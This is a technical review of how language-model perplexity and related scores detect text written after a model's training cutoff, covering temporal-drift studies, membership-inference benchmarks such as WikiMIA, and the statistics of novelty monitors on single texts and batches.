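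How much a shift harms a model is a poor guide to how easily a monitor will detect it. Missing the change of period did no harm in the classification task, because all five models were slightly more accurate on the shifted programs. Structural changes lowered accuracy by 13 to 16 percentage points on one set of Python programs, yet no detector averaged an AUROC above 0.59 on such changes across the classification tasks. In code search, vocabulary changes badly damaged the rankings, and the model's own matching score detected them with an AUROC of 0.873.

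### Which results carry over

Large changes of source are easy to detect in most of these studies, regardless of the model or score. The annual reports are an exception, since no score detected them well even though they differ from most of the Pile in genre. In both studies that measured distances, larger models helped detect near shifts on CLINC150, but this benefit did not extend to every kind of score or every dataset.

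The ranking of scores varies between experiments. Perplexity beat Mahalanobis distance on Pythia but lost to it in summarisation, and the likelihood ratio beat plain likelihood on requests but not on text-message spam. Changing the model may matter less than changing the text. When Saghir repeated four comparisons on five models from four families, the distance stayed on the same side of chance in 19 of the 20 cases. If a distance ranks some kind of text backwards, switching to another model of similar size probably won't fix it.

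The choice of layer matters most where the outputs of different problems look alike. Wang and colleagues point out that answers in mathematics consist largely of the same digits and symbols, so unrelated problems can end with nearly identical embeddings. They therefore followed each text through all 32 layers of Llama 2. Up to about the 20th layer, familiar and unfamiliar problems changed by similar amounts. After that, the representations of familiar problems soon settled down while those of unfamiliar ones went on changing. Their score averages the change in Mahalanobis distance from each layer to the next:

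TV = (1/L) × Σₗ | MD(yₗ) − MD(yₗ₋₁) |

Here yₗ is the average embedding at layer l, and L is the number of layers. The score beat the older ones on mathematics. When Saghir adapted it to length-matched input texts on Qwen3-0.6B, it reached 0.805 on spam but only 0.415 on hateful tweets. These results do not refute the original finding, because the adaptation scored the incoming text instead of the generated answer. But a pattern found in arithmetic evidently does not transfer to text in general.

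The reference set has the most direct effect on what a monitor flags. If the set consists of requests to a banking assistant, the monitor would almost certainly flag both the meteorite report and a report of a football match. With a year of agency news as the reference, it would pass the football report and might well pass the meteorite report too. An operator could narrow the set further, for example to reports of disasters, but those are the reports that the meteorite report most resembles.

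## Perplexity of news written after training ended

News published after a model's training cutoff offers a natural experiment, because the events a newspaper reports change every day while its style changes slowly. If these articles have higher perplexity than earlier ones from the same source, the new content is a more likely cause than a change of publisher, genre or layout. Most of that content is new only in its details, since one year's elections, football matches and trials resemble the last year's. The experiments therefore mainly measure how much perplexity rises when the training data contains no other coverage of the events in an article. An unprecedented event may raise it further, but it is unclear by how much.

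### One current model and one out of date

*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021), the founding study, compared the perplexity of two models on the same news articles. The stale model's training data ended in September 2017. The control model's training data ran through the test period, 2018 and 2019, but excluded the test articles. Both models had 287 million parameters and training sets of the same size. The researchers used relative perplexity, which is how far the stale model's perplexity exceeded the control's, because some months have longer articles, and these raise a model's perplexity whatever they report. Anything that makes a month's news harder for both models largely cancels out in this comparison.

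| Test collection | Control | Stale model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| CustomNews | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| Scientific abstracts | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

Lazaridou and colleagues attribute the larger gap on CustomNews (16%, compared with 6% on WMT) to the control's training data. On CustomNews, a much larger collection that had grown quickly in recent years, 34.8% of that data came from the test period, compared with only 6.3% on WMT. The larger gap therefore does not mean that the news changed faster in CustomNews.

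The gap widened as the test articles got further from the cutoff. The same pattern appeared for earlier test years and for German news, where the stale model's perplexity was 15% higher. When the researchers instead kept the test articles fixed and moved the training period back in six-month steps, as far as 2012, perplexity kept rising.

A monitor cannot use relative perplexity on breaking news, because training the control model requires other articles from the same months. It can use only the stale model's perplexity, which also varies with an article's length, subject and style.

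### Which words become harder to predict

The stale model's performance worsened fastest on proper nouns and numbers. It did badly on political names such as "Bolsonaro", "Pompeo" and "Khashoggi", and on terms such as "MeToo", which had become much more prominent. Performance on common nouns worsened more slowly, but these words are so frequent that they drove the overall trend. Performance also worsened faster on politics and sport articles than on lifestyle articles.

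Lazaridou and colleagues also identified 287 "emerging new words", which occurred at least 50 times in the test articles and were either absent from the training data or at least five times rarer there. These words included "Ardern", the surname of New Zealand's new prime minister, and "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning. The stale model's average perplexity on them was 110, about five times its average for all words.

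Even so, these words can explain only part of the 6% gap on WMT. They were mentioned 87,636 times in 24,000 test articles, or about 0.7% of the text at the collection's average length of 551 words per article. If the control predicted them about as well as other words, they account for roughly a sixth of the gap. Even if it had predicted them all with certainty, they would account for only about half. Much of the rise must therefore come from words that were already fairly common in the training data but now appeared alongside different words or at different frequencies. This is weak evidence that perplexity responds to more than new vocabulary, although a change in the mix of familiar subjects would have the same effect.

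### First and second mentions

The stale model's perplexity on emerging words was 695 at their first mention in an article and 76 at their second, when the first was still in the model's context. Lazaridou and colleagues attribute the drop to the Transformer's attention mechanism, which draws on earlier tokens to predict the next one and can therefore copy a word from the preceding text.

When the first mention was too far back for the model to use, perplexity at the second was 2,719. This is higher than at a first mention, perhaps because a word that returns after such a long gap is incidental to the article. Much of the fall in perplexity between first and second mentions therefore depends on the model having the earlier mention available. Models with longer contexts can copy words from further back, which helps them process new material but makes perplexity a weaker signal that the material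 is new.

As an illustration, take a 500-word article with five first mentions of emerging words and ten repeats, and let every other word have the stale model's average perplexity of 22.45:

ln PPL = [ 5 × ln 694.95 + 10 × ln 75.95 + 485 × ln 22.45 ] / 500 = 3.170

PPL = 23.8

The article's perplexity is only 6% above average, although it introduces five new words and uses them fifteen times in all. If the model could not copy, and each repeat had a perplexity of 2,719, the article's perplexity would be 25.6, a rise of 14%. The article is invented, and the perplexity of ordinary words varies far more than this between real articles.

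A further experiment shows the same dilution in real data. It used dynamic evaluation, in which the model continues training on the test articles in order of publication, so that it can learn from Monday's news before scoring Tuesday's. This cut the perplexity of emerging words by 40%, from 110 to 66, but reduced overall perplexity by only about 1%, from 22.45 to 22.17.

As a side effect of continued training, the updated model did worse on articles from earlier years, and the older the articles were, the worse it did. *TiC-LM* (2025), a benchmark built from 114 successive snapshots of the web archive Common Crawl, reports significant forgetting of older snapshots when models train only on new ones. For a model updated this way, high perplexity may mean that a text is old.

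Older training data did not always make models worse at answering questions about recent news. Lazaridou and colleagues asked questions about news articles from 2009 and supplied the article each time, so the models could copy the answer from it. A model trained on news up to the end of 2008 scored the same as one trained up to the end of 2009. When models had no supporting text, their accuracy on questions about who held government office in 2019 fell substantially as the training data got older.

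### Scoring only part of the text

If averaging over a whole article hides the new words, averaging over fewer words can help. News reports put the main facts first, so most first mentions should come early. If all five first mentions in the invented article fall within its first 50 words, and the repeats come later, the perplexity of those 50 words is 31.6. That is 41% above average, compared with 6% for the whole article.

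The meteorite report gives a weaker signal because it contains no new words. Suppose that the first "meteorite" has a probability of one in 100,000 and every other word is of average difficulty. The perplexity of the whole 500-word report then rises by 1.7%, and that of its first 50 words by 18%. The 18% rise may be large enough to detect, but an unusual surname in the opening sentence of a report on a village council could produce the same rise. Openings are also harder to predict than later passages because the model has little context, so a monitor would have to compare them only with other openings.

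The other remedy is to score the worst-predicted tokens wherever they fall. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025), for example, used Llama-3-8B to measure the perplexity of each token in scientific abstracts published after the model's cutoff. In one abstract, the phrase "distortions-sensitive" had an average perplexity of about 555,000 per token, which put it in the top 0.18% for abstracts in the same journal. Each part of the phrase is ordinary English, but the model failed to predict the combination. The meteorite report is also unusual because of its combinations.

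But the top 0.18% still includes about one token in 560, so a long text is likely to contain some. If such tokens were scattered at random, a monitor that raised an alarm at each one would flag roughly half of all ordinary 400-token texts. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but it would also miss first mentions like those of the emerging words, whose typical perplexity of 695 is far below 555,000. In news, the worst-predicted tokens are likely to include surnames, place names and figures, few of which indicate whether an event is unprecedented.

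### Do larger models close the gap?

Lazaridou and colleagues tested whether a larger model would go out of date more slowly by training a stale model with 448 million parameters, 60% more than before. Its perplexity was about 5.5% lower than the smaller stale model's, but it went out of date at the same rate. By late 2019, its perplexity was higher than that of the smaller control model, which had been trained on text from the two years the larger model was missing.

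Both of those models are tiny by today's standards. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, tested 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters on text from January 2017 to November 2023, including articles from the BBC's front page. They used each model's probabilities to compress the text. The size of the compressed file is almost exactly the text's total negative log-probability, so a worse compression rate means a higher log-perplexity. The table gives the compressed size of BBC news as a percentage of the original size:

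| Compressor | 2017–2022 | 2023 | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 8.13 | 8.53 | 4.9% |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 7.24 | 7.99 | 10.3% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 7.75 | 8.11 | 4.7% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 6.66 | 7.37 | 10.7% |
| gzip | 36.49 | 37.29 | 2.2% |

These increases correspond to a rise in perplexity per token of about 8% for the smaller Llama 2 and 16% for the larger, assuming the ratio of characters to tokens that the researchers' figures give for Llama 2 on Wikipedia. The gap grew with model size, likely because larger models memorise more of the news from their training period and so predict the old articles better. The largest Llama 2 still compressed news from 2023 better than the smallest compressed news from earlier years.

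Gzip, in the last row of the table, is an ordinary file compressor with no training data, and it also did worse on news from 2023. The articles themselves must have changed, perhaps in length or variety of wording, and this may explain part of the models' increase. But changes in the articles alone cannot explain why two generations of LLaMA diverged on the same BBC news. Both did about equally well on articles up to early 2020. The first generation, trained mostly on web pages from 2017 to 2020, then got rapidly worse, while Llama 2 held steady until its own cutoff in September 2022 and declined sharply after it.

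All 14 models, however, compressed scientific papers from 2023 slightly better than earlier ones, which Li, Guo and colleagues attribute to the consistent style of academic writing. This need not contradict the 8% gap that Lazaridou and colleagues found on abstracts, because they compared the model with one trained on more recent data, whereas Li, Guo and colleagues compared new papers with earlier ones. Research papers report new findings, so their low perplexity suggests that a monitor based only on average perplexity could miss novel input.

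Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025) also found this gap in *Temporal Generalization*, which compared a model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated every month. The first model's perplexity on later news was up to about 30% higher. They then tried to prepare models for the future using only past versions, either by averaging their parameters or by extending the direction in which the parameters had been moving. In tests on models of up to 770 million parameters, no method reliably beat the latest version. They argue that, without strong assumptions about how the world changes, the future can be arbitrarily different.

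For the newest commercial models, the evidence comes from their answers rather than their perplexity. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 on medical guidelines from different years. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the guidelines got more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. Less text has probably been written about recent subjects, so a model's familiarity with them starts to decline well before its training data ends. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) summarises results from FreshBench, a benchmark of dated papers, news and encyclopaedia edits. Newer models were more capable on it but often declined faster on material from after their release. Neither result suggests that scale has made new events familiar to models, though wrong answers are only indirect evidence about perplexity.

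### Finding a cutoff from the curve

Perplexity rises regularly enough after the cutoff that researchers have tried to infer the cutoff from it. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected 500 *New York Times* articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020, along with monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages. For each model, they averaged the perplexity of each month's texts, after discarding the highest and lowest 2.5%, and took the month with the lowest average as the model's "effective cutoff" for that source.

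Perplexity on the newspaper articles rose in early 2020 for several models whose web data ended at about that time. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the method recovers the stated cutoff. But the pandemic also came to dominate the newspaper's coverage in those months. None of the models in this test had been trained on news from after 2020, so there was no control to separate the effect of the cutoff from that of the sudden change in the news. The size of the effect is also hard to judge from the curves because the researchers rescaled each one to run from 0 to 1, which can make a 1% change in perplexity look as large as a 50% change.

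The Wikipedia results avoid the first problem because the same pages recur every month. For models trained on the Pile, which includes a copy of Wikipedia from March 2020, perplexity was lowest on versions from that month, regardless of model size. In newer models, the two dates can be years apart. RedPajama's training data includes a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from 2019. Cheng and colleagues found that this happens because new snapshots of the web contain a lot of old text, and the programs that remove duplicates miss copies with small differences. The model is therefore trained on many near-copies of an old version and few of the latest.

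The method has since become less accurate. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, applied it to 13 base models and found that the month of lowest perplexity missed the true cutoff by 2.7 years on average. The error was six months for the models trained on the Pile, but between three and just over five years for OLMo 2 and the Llama 3 models, whose data ended in December 2023. Several years of changes to the pages had too little effect on average perplexity to outweigh the older copies.

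The researchers got a better estimate of the training cutoff from a much smaller signal, the verb tense a model predicts after a year. They gave each model the words "In", a year and "there", and found the year at which "is", "are" and "will" became more probable than "was" and "were". This estimated the cutoff to within about ten months on average. In another test, they changed only the year at the end of whole sentences, such as "The election was contentious in 2019." The probability of the sentences rose as the year approached the cutoff and dropped sharply beyond it. An article that states its date could therefore score as slightly novel for that reason alone.

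Naming an event had no such effect. The researchers gave four versions of OLMo 2 phrases such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to an event in 2026. Past tense dominated for all the events, including those after the cutoff. The future and present tenses should have become more probable if the models had treated those later events as still to come. The phrases resembled thousands of others about finished events, and the models continued them in the same way. The test covered only verb tense and two fairly small model sizes, but it suggests that stating a year can change predictions when naming an event from after the cutoff does not.

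### Models that end before the event

Web data is hard to date, as RedPajama shows, so a model may have been trained on text about events after its stated cutoff. One solution is to train models only on text whose date is known. In *Time Machine GPT*, Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues (2024) trained a separate model for each year from 2011 to 2022, using news and reconstructed versions of Wikipedia from that year or earlier. They compared these with the more usual kind of model, which was first trained on text up to 2022 and then trained further on text from a given earlier year.

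For years before the pandemic, the test words "coronavirus" and "COVID-19" had much higher perplexity in the strictly dated models than in the comparison models. The names of 310 national leaders showed a similar difference in the years before they took office. Further training on old news had only partly removed what the comparison models had learned from later text.

The result confirms that perplexity is high on a term that appeared after the cutoff, as long as no later text leaked into the training data. But "COVID-19" is an unusually easy case. Health officials coined the term in February 2020, weeks after the first reports of the outbreak. The name identifies later coverage as new, but a warning system would most need to flag those first reports, which had to describe the disease in existing words. The leaders' names show the opposite problem of false alarms, since an unfamiliar name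 in the news usually comes from a normal change of government.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) extended the gap between training and events to most of a century. They tested Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". They grouped the events by decade and measured how well the model predicted the descriptions in bits per byte, which is a text's total negative base-2 log-probability divided by its length in bytes. The descriptions became harder to predict after the cutoff. The increase was most pronounced for events of the 1950s and 1960s, after which the difficulty levelled off.

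A modern newspaper feature supplied the descriptions of events on both sides of the cutoff, so a change in journalistic style between 1900 and 1960 cannot explain the rise. The descriptions are also short, so familiar words dilute the effect of new ones less than they would in a full article.

Because the descriptions are short, however, new vocabulary is a serious rival explanation. A 100-byte description that averages 1 bit of surprisal per byte has 100 bits in total. Replacing one familiar word with an unknown one of the same length, such as "Sputnik", could add 20 bits and raise the average to 1.2 bits per byte. Descriptions of later events contain many such words, including the names of people born after 1930 and of countries and inventions that did not exist then. The test does not separate the surprisal caused by these words from the surprisal caused by the events they describe.

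The levelling off fits the vocabulary explanation well. A name that never occurs in the training data takes about the same number of bits to encode whether its owner became famous in 1960 or in 2000. Once most descriptions contain a few unknown names, the average can't rise much further. If the curve rose because the events were strange, one might expect it to keep rising as the world grew less like that of 1930. This is only a weak argument against that explanation, because nobody knows how many bits strange events should add.

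The developers' filter let some later text into the training data, so talkie has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier, smaller version clearly had information about Roosevelt's presidency. Leaks like these would lower the surprisal of events in the 1930s and 1940s, and could be one reason the rise is clearest only in the 1950s.

The test could be better controlled by using a second model that Levine and colleagues trained. This "modern twin" has the same design as talkie but was trained on present-day web pages, and they used it for comparisons on standard benchmarks. Subtracting the twin's surprisal from talkie's for each description would remove whatever makes a description hard for any model, much as the control did in 2021. It would not remove the effect of new names, because they appear only in the twin's training data.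 Removing that effect would require rewriting the descriptions with names and terms that were current in 1930, or comparing expected and unexpected events described in equally familiar words.

### Separating a word's date from its context

The idea for the talkie test came from temporal language models, which learn when a text was written as well as what it contains. In *A Model of the Language Process*, Duderstadt and Helm (2026) built one, TLM-1, by further training an existing model on about 750 million words of American English from 1990 to 2019. Each training text began with a token for its year, and the model learned to fill in missing words or a missing year from the rest of the text.

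Asking such a model directly for the likeliest word in a given year worked badly. In "President ___ made a speech today", TLM-1 preferred "Obama" for every year. Duderstadt and Helm therefore split the probability into parts with Bayes' rule:

P(word | context, year) = [ P(year | word, context) / P(year | context) ] × P(word | context)

The fraction measures how much the word changes the evidence about the date that the surrounding text already provides. The last factor is the word's general probability in that context, regardless of the year. In an invented example for 1995, "Obama" has a general probability of 0.9 and a fraction of 0.06, while "Clinton" has 0.01 and 3.6. The products are 0.054 and 0.036, so "Obama" has the higher score even though the date evidence strongly favours "Clinton". When Duderstadt and Helm replaced the last factor with equal probabilities for the four most likely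 words, the model matched each president to the right years.

Ordinary perplexity does not distinguish words that are improbable because they belong to another period from words that are rare in every period. Only the first kind is evidence of a new date. A temporal model can in principle tell a name that has just entered the news from one that was always obscure.

Changes in language can also be detected when no new words appear. Duderstadt and Helm looked at which words could replace "cell" in sentences from different years. In the early 1990s, the substitutes were mostly biology terms and words for enclosures. Later substitutes included "flip" and "smart", from descriptions of phones. They scored each word they studied by how sharply its substitutes divided into separate groups by period. The typical score was about 0.2 for 50 words that had gained new meanings, compared with about 0.02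 for the numbers from one to twenty. All 50 words existed before 1990, so checking for words missing from the training data would not reveal any of these changes.

This is still evidence about what words mean and when texts were written. An unprecedented event can be reported in words like "meteorite" and "parliament", which have kept their meanings for decades and don't help much in dating a text. TLM-1 also has year tokens only for 1990 to 2019, so it could only spread its probability for the meteorite report over those thirty years.

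## Detecting a single new text, or a batch of them

News from after a model's cutoff has higher perplexity on average, but whether a monitor can flag an individual article depends on how much the scores of new and ordinary articles overlap. Suppose new articles average 8% higher perplexity, while ordinary articles often differ from one another by 50%. Most new articles would then score within the ordinary range, and the monitor could not reliably pick them out.

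The best evidence on this overlap comes from research on membership inference, the problem of determining whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Researchers usually assume that training on a text makes a model better at predicting it, so they treat low perplexity as evidence that the text was in the data. The same score can be used to detect new text, with high perplexity suggesting that the text was not in the data.

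### The WikiMIA benchmark

*Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used test set called WikiMIA. It contains 394 Wikipedia pages about events from 2023 onwards, such as armed forces seizing Sudan's National Public Health Laboratory in April 2023. These pages appeared too late for the tested models' training data. The set also contains 394 event pages from before 2017, which most of the models had probably seen, because developers commonly train on Wikipedia. The researchers cut the passages to 32, 64, 128 or 256 words and tested each length separately.

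They also introduced a score called Min-K%, which ignores all but the least probable tokens:

Min-K%(x) = (1/|S|) × Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_t₋₁), summed over the tokens in S

Here S is the set of the k% of the text's tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, and |S| is the number of tokens in that set. The researchers set k to 20. A low value suggests that the text is new, because new texts tend to contain a few names or terms to which the model gives low probabilities.

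In a 40-token passage, Min-K% averages over the eight worst-predicted tokens. If the surprisal of one of them rises from 8 to 12 in natural logarithms, the log-perplexity changes by 4/40 = 0.1 and Min-K% by 4/8 = 0.5. The practical gain is much less than fivefold because old passages also contain rare names, which make Min-K% vary more between ordinary passages than log-perplexity does. In a 400-token article, Min-K% averages over 80 tokens, so a single surprising word like "meteorite" would still have little effect.

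In the original tests, Min-K% had an average AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for perplexity. Kwak and Kim (2026), in *Gap-K%*, report results for five models at three passage lengths:

| Model | Perplexity, 32 words | Min-K%, 32 words | Perplexity, 64 words | Min-K%, 64 words | Perplexity, 128 words | Min-K%, 128 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 1.4 billion | 0.610 | 0.633 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.633 | 0.668 |
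| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 0.638 | 0.663 | 0.607 | 0.650 | 0.651 | 0.695 |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.654 | 0.681 | 0.619 | 0.665 | 0.658 | 0.707 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 0.675 | 0.668 | 0.636 | 0.660 | 0.678 | 0.715 |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 0.708 | 0.706 | 0.679 | 0.699 | 0.708 | 0.738 |
| Average | 0.657 | 0.670 | 0.625 | 0.658 | 0.666 | 0.705 |

Making passages four times as long raised perplexity's average AUROC only from 0.657 to 0.666. If every word supplied independent evidence, the gap between the two groups would have doubled relative to their spread, and the AUROC would have risen to about 0.79. Passages evidently differ in ways that persist from word to word, such as subject and style, and scoring more of a passage does not average these differences away.

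In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026) improved on perplexity with two adjustments, which they tested on GPT-NeoX-20B. The first scores each distinct token only where it first appears in the passage, which removes the effect of copying from earlier text. This raised the AUROC from 0.685 to 0.710. The second subtracts half the entropy of the model's prediction at each position, so that a word counts for less where the model was already uncertain. This alone raised the AUROC to 0.723. Using both adjustments raised it to 0.743, but the two groups of passages still overlap heavily.

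### How many texts a threshold would catch

At a practical threshold, these scores miss most of the old passages. Papers on membership inference usually report the share of old passages a score detects when it wrongly flags 5% of the new ones as old. In Kwak and Kim's tests, Min-K% detected 20% of the old passages at 32 words and 18% at the two longer lengths, averaged over the five models. Perplexity detected between 12% and 17%. Ke and colleagues tested a partly different set of five models and found rates of 14% to 20% for Min-K%, with an average of 12% for perplexity.

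A novelty monitor needs the opposite rate, the share of new passages it flags when it wrongly flags 5% of the old ones. Swapping which group the detector is meant to flag leaves the AUROC unchanged but can change this rate, which depends on the other end of the score distribution. If both groups' scores follow normal curves with the same spread, the two rates are equal. An AUROC of 0.705 then implies a rate of 19%, close to the 18% that Kwak and Kim measured for Min-K% at 128 words. At that false-alarm rate, a monitor would probably flag about one new passage in five.

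### Memorised passages

The models probably trained on the old passages in WikiMIA, which can lower the perplexity of those passages below that of equally ordinary unseen text. By contrast, almost everything a monitor receives is unseen, including routine football reports. If memorisation caused most of the perplexity gap between WikiMIA's old and new passages, the benchmark would give little reason to expect that perplexity could separate new events from routine ones.

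*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested Pythia models on Wikipedia articles from the training data and held-out articles from the same collection. With the 12-billion-parameter model, perplexity distinguished the two sets with an AUROC of 0.516, barely better than guessing. Replacing the held-out articles with ones created from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the date of the training copy, raised the AUROC to 0.680. If the scores are normally distributed, these figures correspond to gaps of 0.06 and 0.66 standard deviations, so memorisation accounts for less than a tenth of the larger gap.

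Later benchmarks also find that memorisation has a weak effect on most text. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched seen and unseen texts for wording and length, and for date and quality where possible. On data from the first stage of training, perplexity had average AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.58 across four sizes of OLMo 2, and Min-K% had 0.55 to 0.59. *CheckMIABench* (2026) also reports limited performance when the seen and unseen texts are comparable.

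Detection is more accurate in some cases, however. The more effective methods in *OLMo-Detect* averaged 0.86 on purpose-built sets of mathematics problems. Duan and colleagues also found that detection improved when a model trained on the same data several times. Old Wikipedia pages about well-known events may have many copies across the web, so models could memorise the pages in WikiMIA more strongly than a random sample of Wikipedia.

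Designers can avoid the problem by setting the threshold on ordinary texts that the model has not seen. A result from Duan and colleagues indicates how such a monitor would perform. At the perplexity threshold where 5% of the later Wikipedia articles passed as familiar, only 24% of the held-out articles from the original test set did. A monitor with this threshold would catch 95% of the later articles but raise a false alarm on 76% of the earlier ones.

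### Year numbers

The second confound is that the two halves of WikiMIA are easy to tell apart without a language model. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on the counts of common words in 80% of the passages and tested it on the rest. The AUROC was 0.988 for 32-word passages and 0.994 for 128-word ones, far above any score based on the models' predictions. The most useful words included "2014", "2022" and "2023", because Wikipedia's pages about events nearly always give the date. On random splits of seven sources in the Pile, the same classifier had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55, as expected when there is no real difference to find.

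This does not prove that perplexity responds mainly to the years, but van Adrichem and colleagues found that changing only the year in a sentence lowers the sentence's probability once the year is past the cutoff. In a short passage, the effect could be substantial. Suppose a model gives "2023" a probability of one in a thousand where it would give a familiar year one in ten. The extra surprisal is 4.6 in natural logarithms, which raises the perplexity of a 40-token passage by 12%. A version of WikiMIA with every date removed would show how much of the gap remains.

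If the aim is only to recognise text written after the cutoff, searching for recent year numbers would work better than perplexity on material like this, and it takes almost no compute. The search would help less with breaking news, since agency reports usually say "on Monday" and leave out the year. A monitor whose WikiMIA score came from dates would lose most of its ability to recognise the meteorite report as new.

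Texts from two periods can differ even without dates. Meeus and colleagues applied their classifier to abstracts of scientific papers, which rarely mention years, and it still reached 0.596. The words that helped it included "training" and "github", which suggests that researchers' topics had changed. This is closer to novelty of content, but the change is gradual and spread across thousands of papers.

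Some methods get much higher scores on WikiMIA by learning what recent passages look like. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Can Help Detect Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, trained a model further on a small sample of the new passages and then measured how far the perplexity of each remaining passage fell. It fell further for new passages than for old ones, and using the drop as the score raised the AUROC for a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA from 0.64 to 0.92. When Shi, Xiang and colleagues tried the technique on matched texts, it lowered perplexity's average AUROC by 0.01.

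ReCaLL, which places passages known to be new in front of a text and measures the change in the text's likelihood, shows the same contrast. Its AUROC was 0.961 for one model on an updated version of WikiMIA but averaged 0.46 on the matched texts. Both methods detect a resemblance to recent text, which a monitor can use once it has examples from the new period. It has no such examples when the first report of an unprecedented event arrives.

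### The effect of a longer gap

Duan and colleagues also tested how detection changes with time since the cutoff. They collected scientific preprints from seven months between August 2020 and June 2023 and compared each set with papers from the Pile, which has none from after the summer of 2020. Detection was generally better for later preprints, which the researchers suggest is because new terms and ideas gradually enter the language. In their Wikipedia test, an average of over 30% of the seven-word sequences in a held-out article also occurred in the training data, compared with 14% for the later articles.

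Unusual wording can produce a similar gap even when no time has passed. Duan and colleagues kept only the original held-out Wikipedia articles that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data. Perplexity's AUROC rose from 0.516 to 0.666, almost as high as for articles written more than three years later. A text's high perplexity therefore cannot show whether it is recent or merely unlike most of the training data. The later articles are also not all about recent events, since editors write new pages on old subjects too.

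Yi and Li (2026), in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, updated WikiMIA with events from March to September 2025. On 32-word passages, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.730 for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, whose training data dates from 2020, and 0.591 for the much newer Qwen3-8B. The AUROCs for Min-K% were 0.773 for Pythia and 0.568 for Qwen3-8B. This fits the pattern, though the test used only about 230 passages and the two models differ in many other ways. Kwak and Kim tested Min-K% on 64-word passages from the same collection and found AUROCs of 0.711 for Llama 3.1 and 0.651 for Gemma 2. These models were released in 2024, so newer models gave results similar to those of older models on the original benchmark.

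Because the gap grows over time, a novelty monitor's signal is weakest for events soon after the cutoff. A threshold fixed when the model is released will also flag more and more ordinary text as months pass. The operator can prevent this by resetting the threshold using recent routine articles, but this removes the part of the gap that comes from the date. Only the perplexity added by the event itself remains, and none of these benchmarks measures that separately.

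### Averaging over many texts

A signal too weak to classify one text can still be strong in the average of many. Suppose that the scores of ordinary and new texts follow normal curves with equal spread, and that the means are d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. An AUROC of 0.65, typical of perplexity on WikiMIA, corresponds to a d of about 0.54. A threshold that flags 5% of ordinary texts would flag 14% of new ones, so it is useless for deciding whether to let a single text through.

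If the monitor averages n independent scores, the spread of the average shrinks by a factor of √n while the gap between the means stays the same. With 100 texts, that gap is 5.4 standard errors. A threshold that raises a false alarm on 5% of ordinary batches would catch more than 99.9% of batches of new texts.

This calculation fails if the scores within a batch tend to rise and fall together. When every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ and each score has a variance of σ², the variance of the average is

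(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With n = 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, in calm periods and crises alike, the variance is 10.9 times as large as for independent texts. The table shows how many standard errors separate the averages of ordinary and new batches:

| Texts in the batch | Independent scores | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 17.2 | 1.7 |

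In the correlated case, 100 texts carry about as much information as nine independent ones, and the separation cannot exceed d/√ρ, or 1.7, however many texts the monitor collects. At the 5% threshold, the monitor would catch only half of the new batches. An operator who wrongly assumed independence would set the threshold too low, and 31% of ordinary batches, instead of 5%, would set off an alarm.

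Reports of a single event are correlated because newspapers reprint agency copy with small changes, and even reporters who write their own articles quote the same officials and use the same place names and casualty figures. They also follow the same conventions for that type of story, so if one account of an earthquake is easy to predict, others probably are too. Coverage from a calm week can be just as correlated when most of it concerns one budget or one cup final.

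Each report's score can be treated as the sum of the average for all news, an effect of the event, and an effect of the individual article. Averaging over more reports reduces the effects of individual articles but not the effect of the event, which all the reports share. A thousand reports of the meteorite strike would therefore give a precise measurement of how predictable the coverage of that event is. If formulaic wording kept that coverage's perplexity below average, a larger batch would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

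To reduce the correlation, a monitor could keep one report from each group of near-duplicates or sample texts about many different events. Wider sampling makes it easier to detect that the model's training data is out of date, because almost all recent news contributes to the signal, but it makes a single unprecedented event harder to detect. If only 10 texts in a batch of 100 concern the event, the gap between the means falls to a tenth of its size. Even with independent scores, the gap is then only 0.54 standard errors, no better than for a single text.

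### False alarms when new events are rare

Detection rates also look worse given how rare new events are. Suppose a monitor scores a million texts a day, and 100 of them report something unprecedented. With a d of 0.54 and a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary texts, the monitor raises about 50,000 false alarms and catches 14 of the 100 reports, so about one alarm in 3,700 is correct.

A stricter threshold does not help much. If the monitor flags only one ordinary text in a thousand, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day but catches only 0.5% of the new reports, or one every two days. About one alarm in 1,800 is correct. That proportion is only twice as high as before because the two curves overlap so much that even extreme scores come mostly from ordinary texts.

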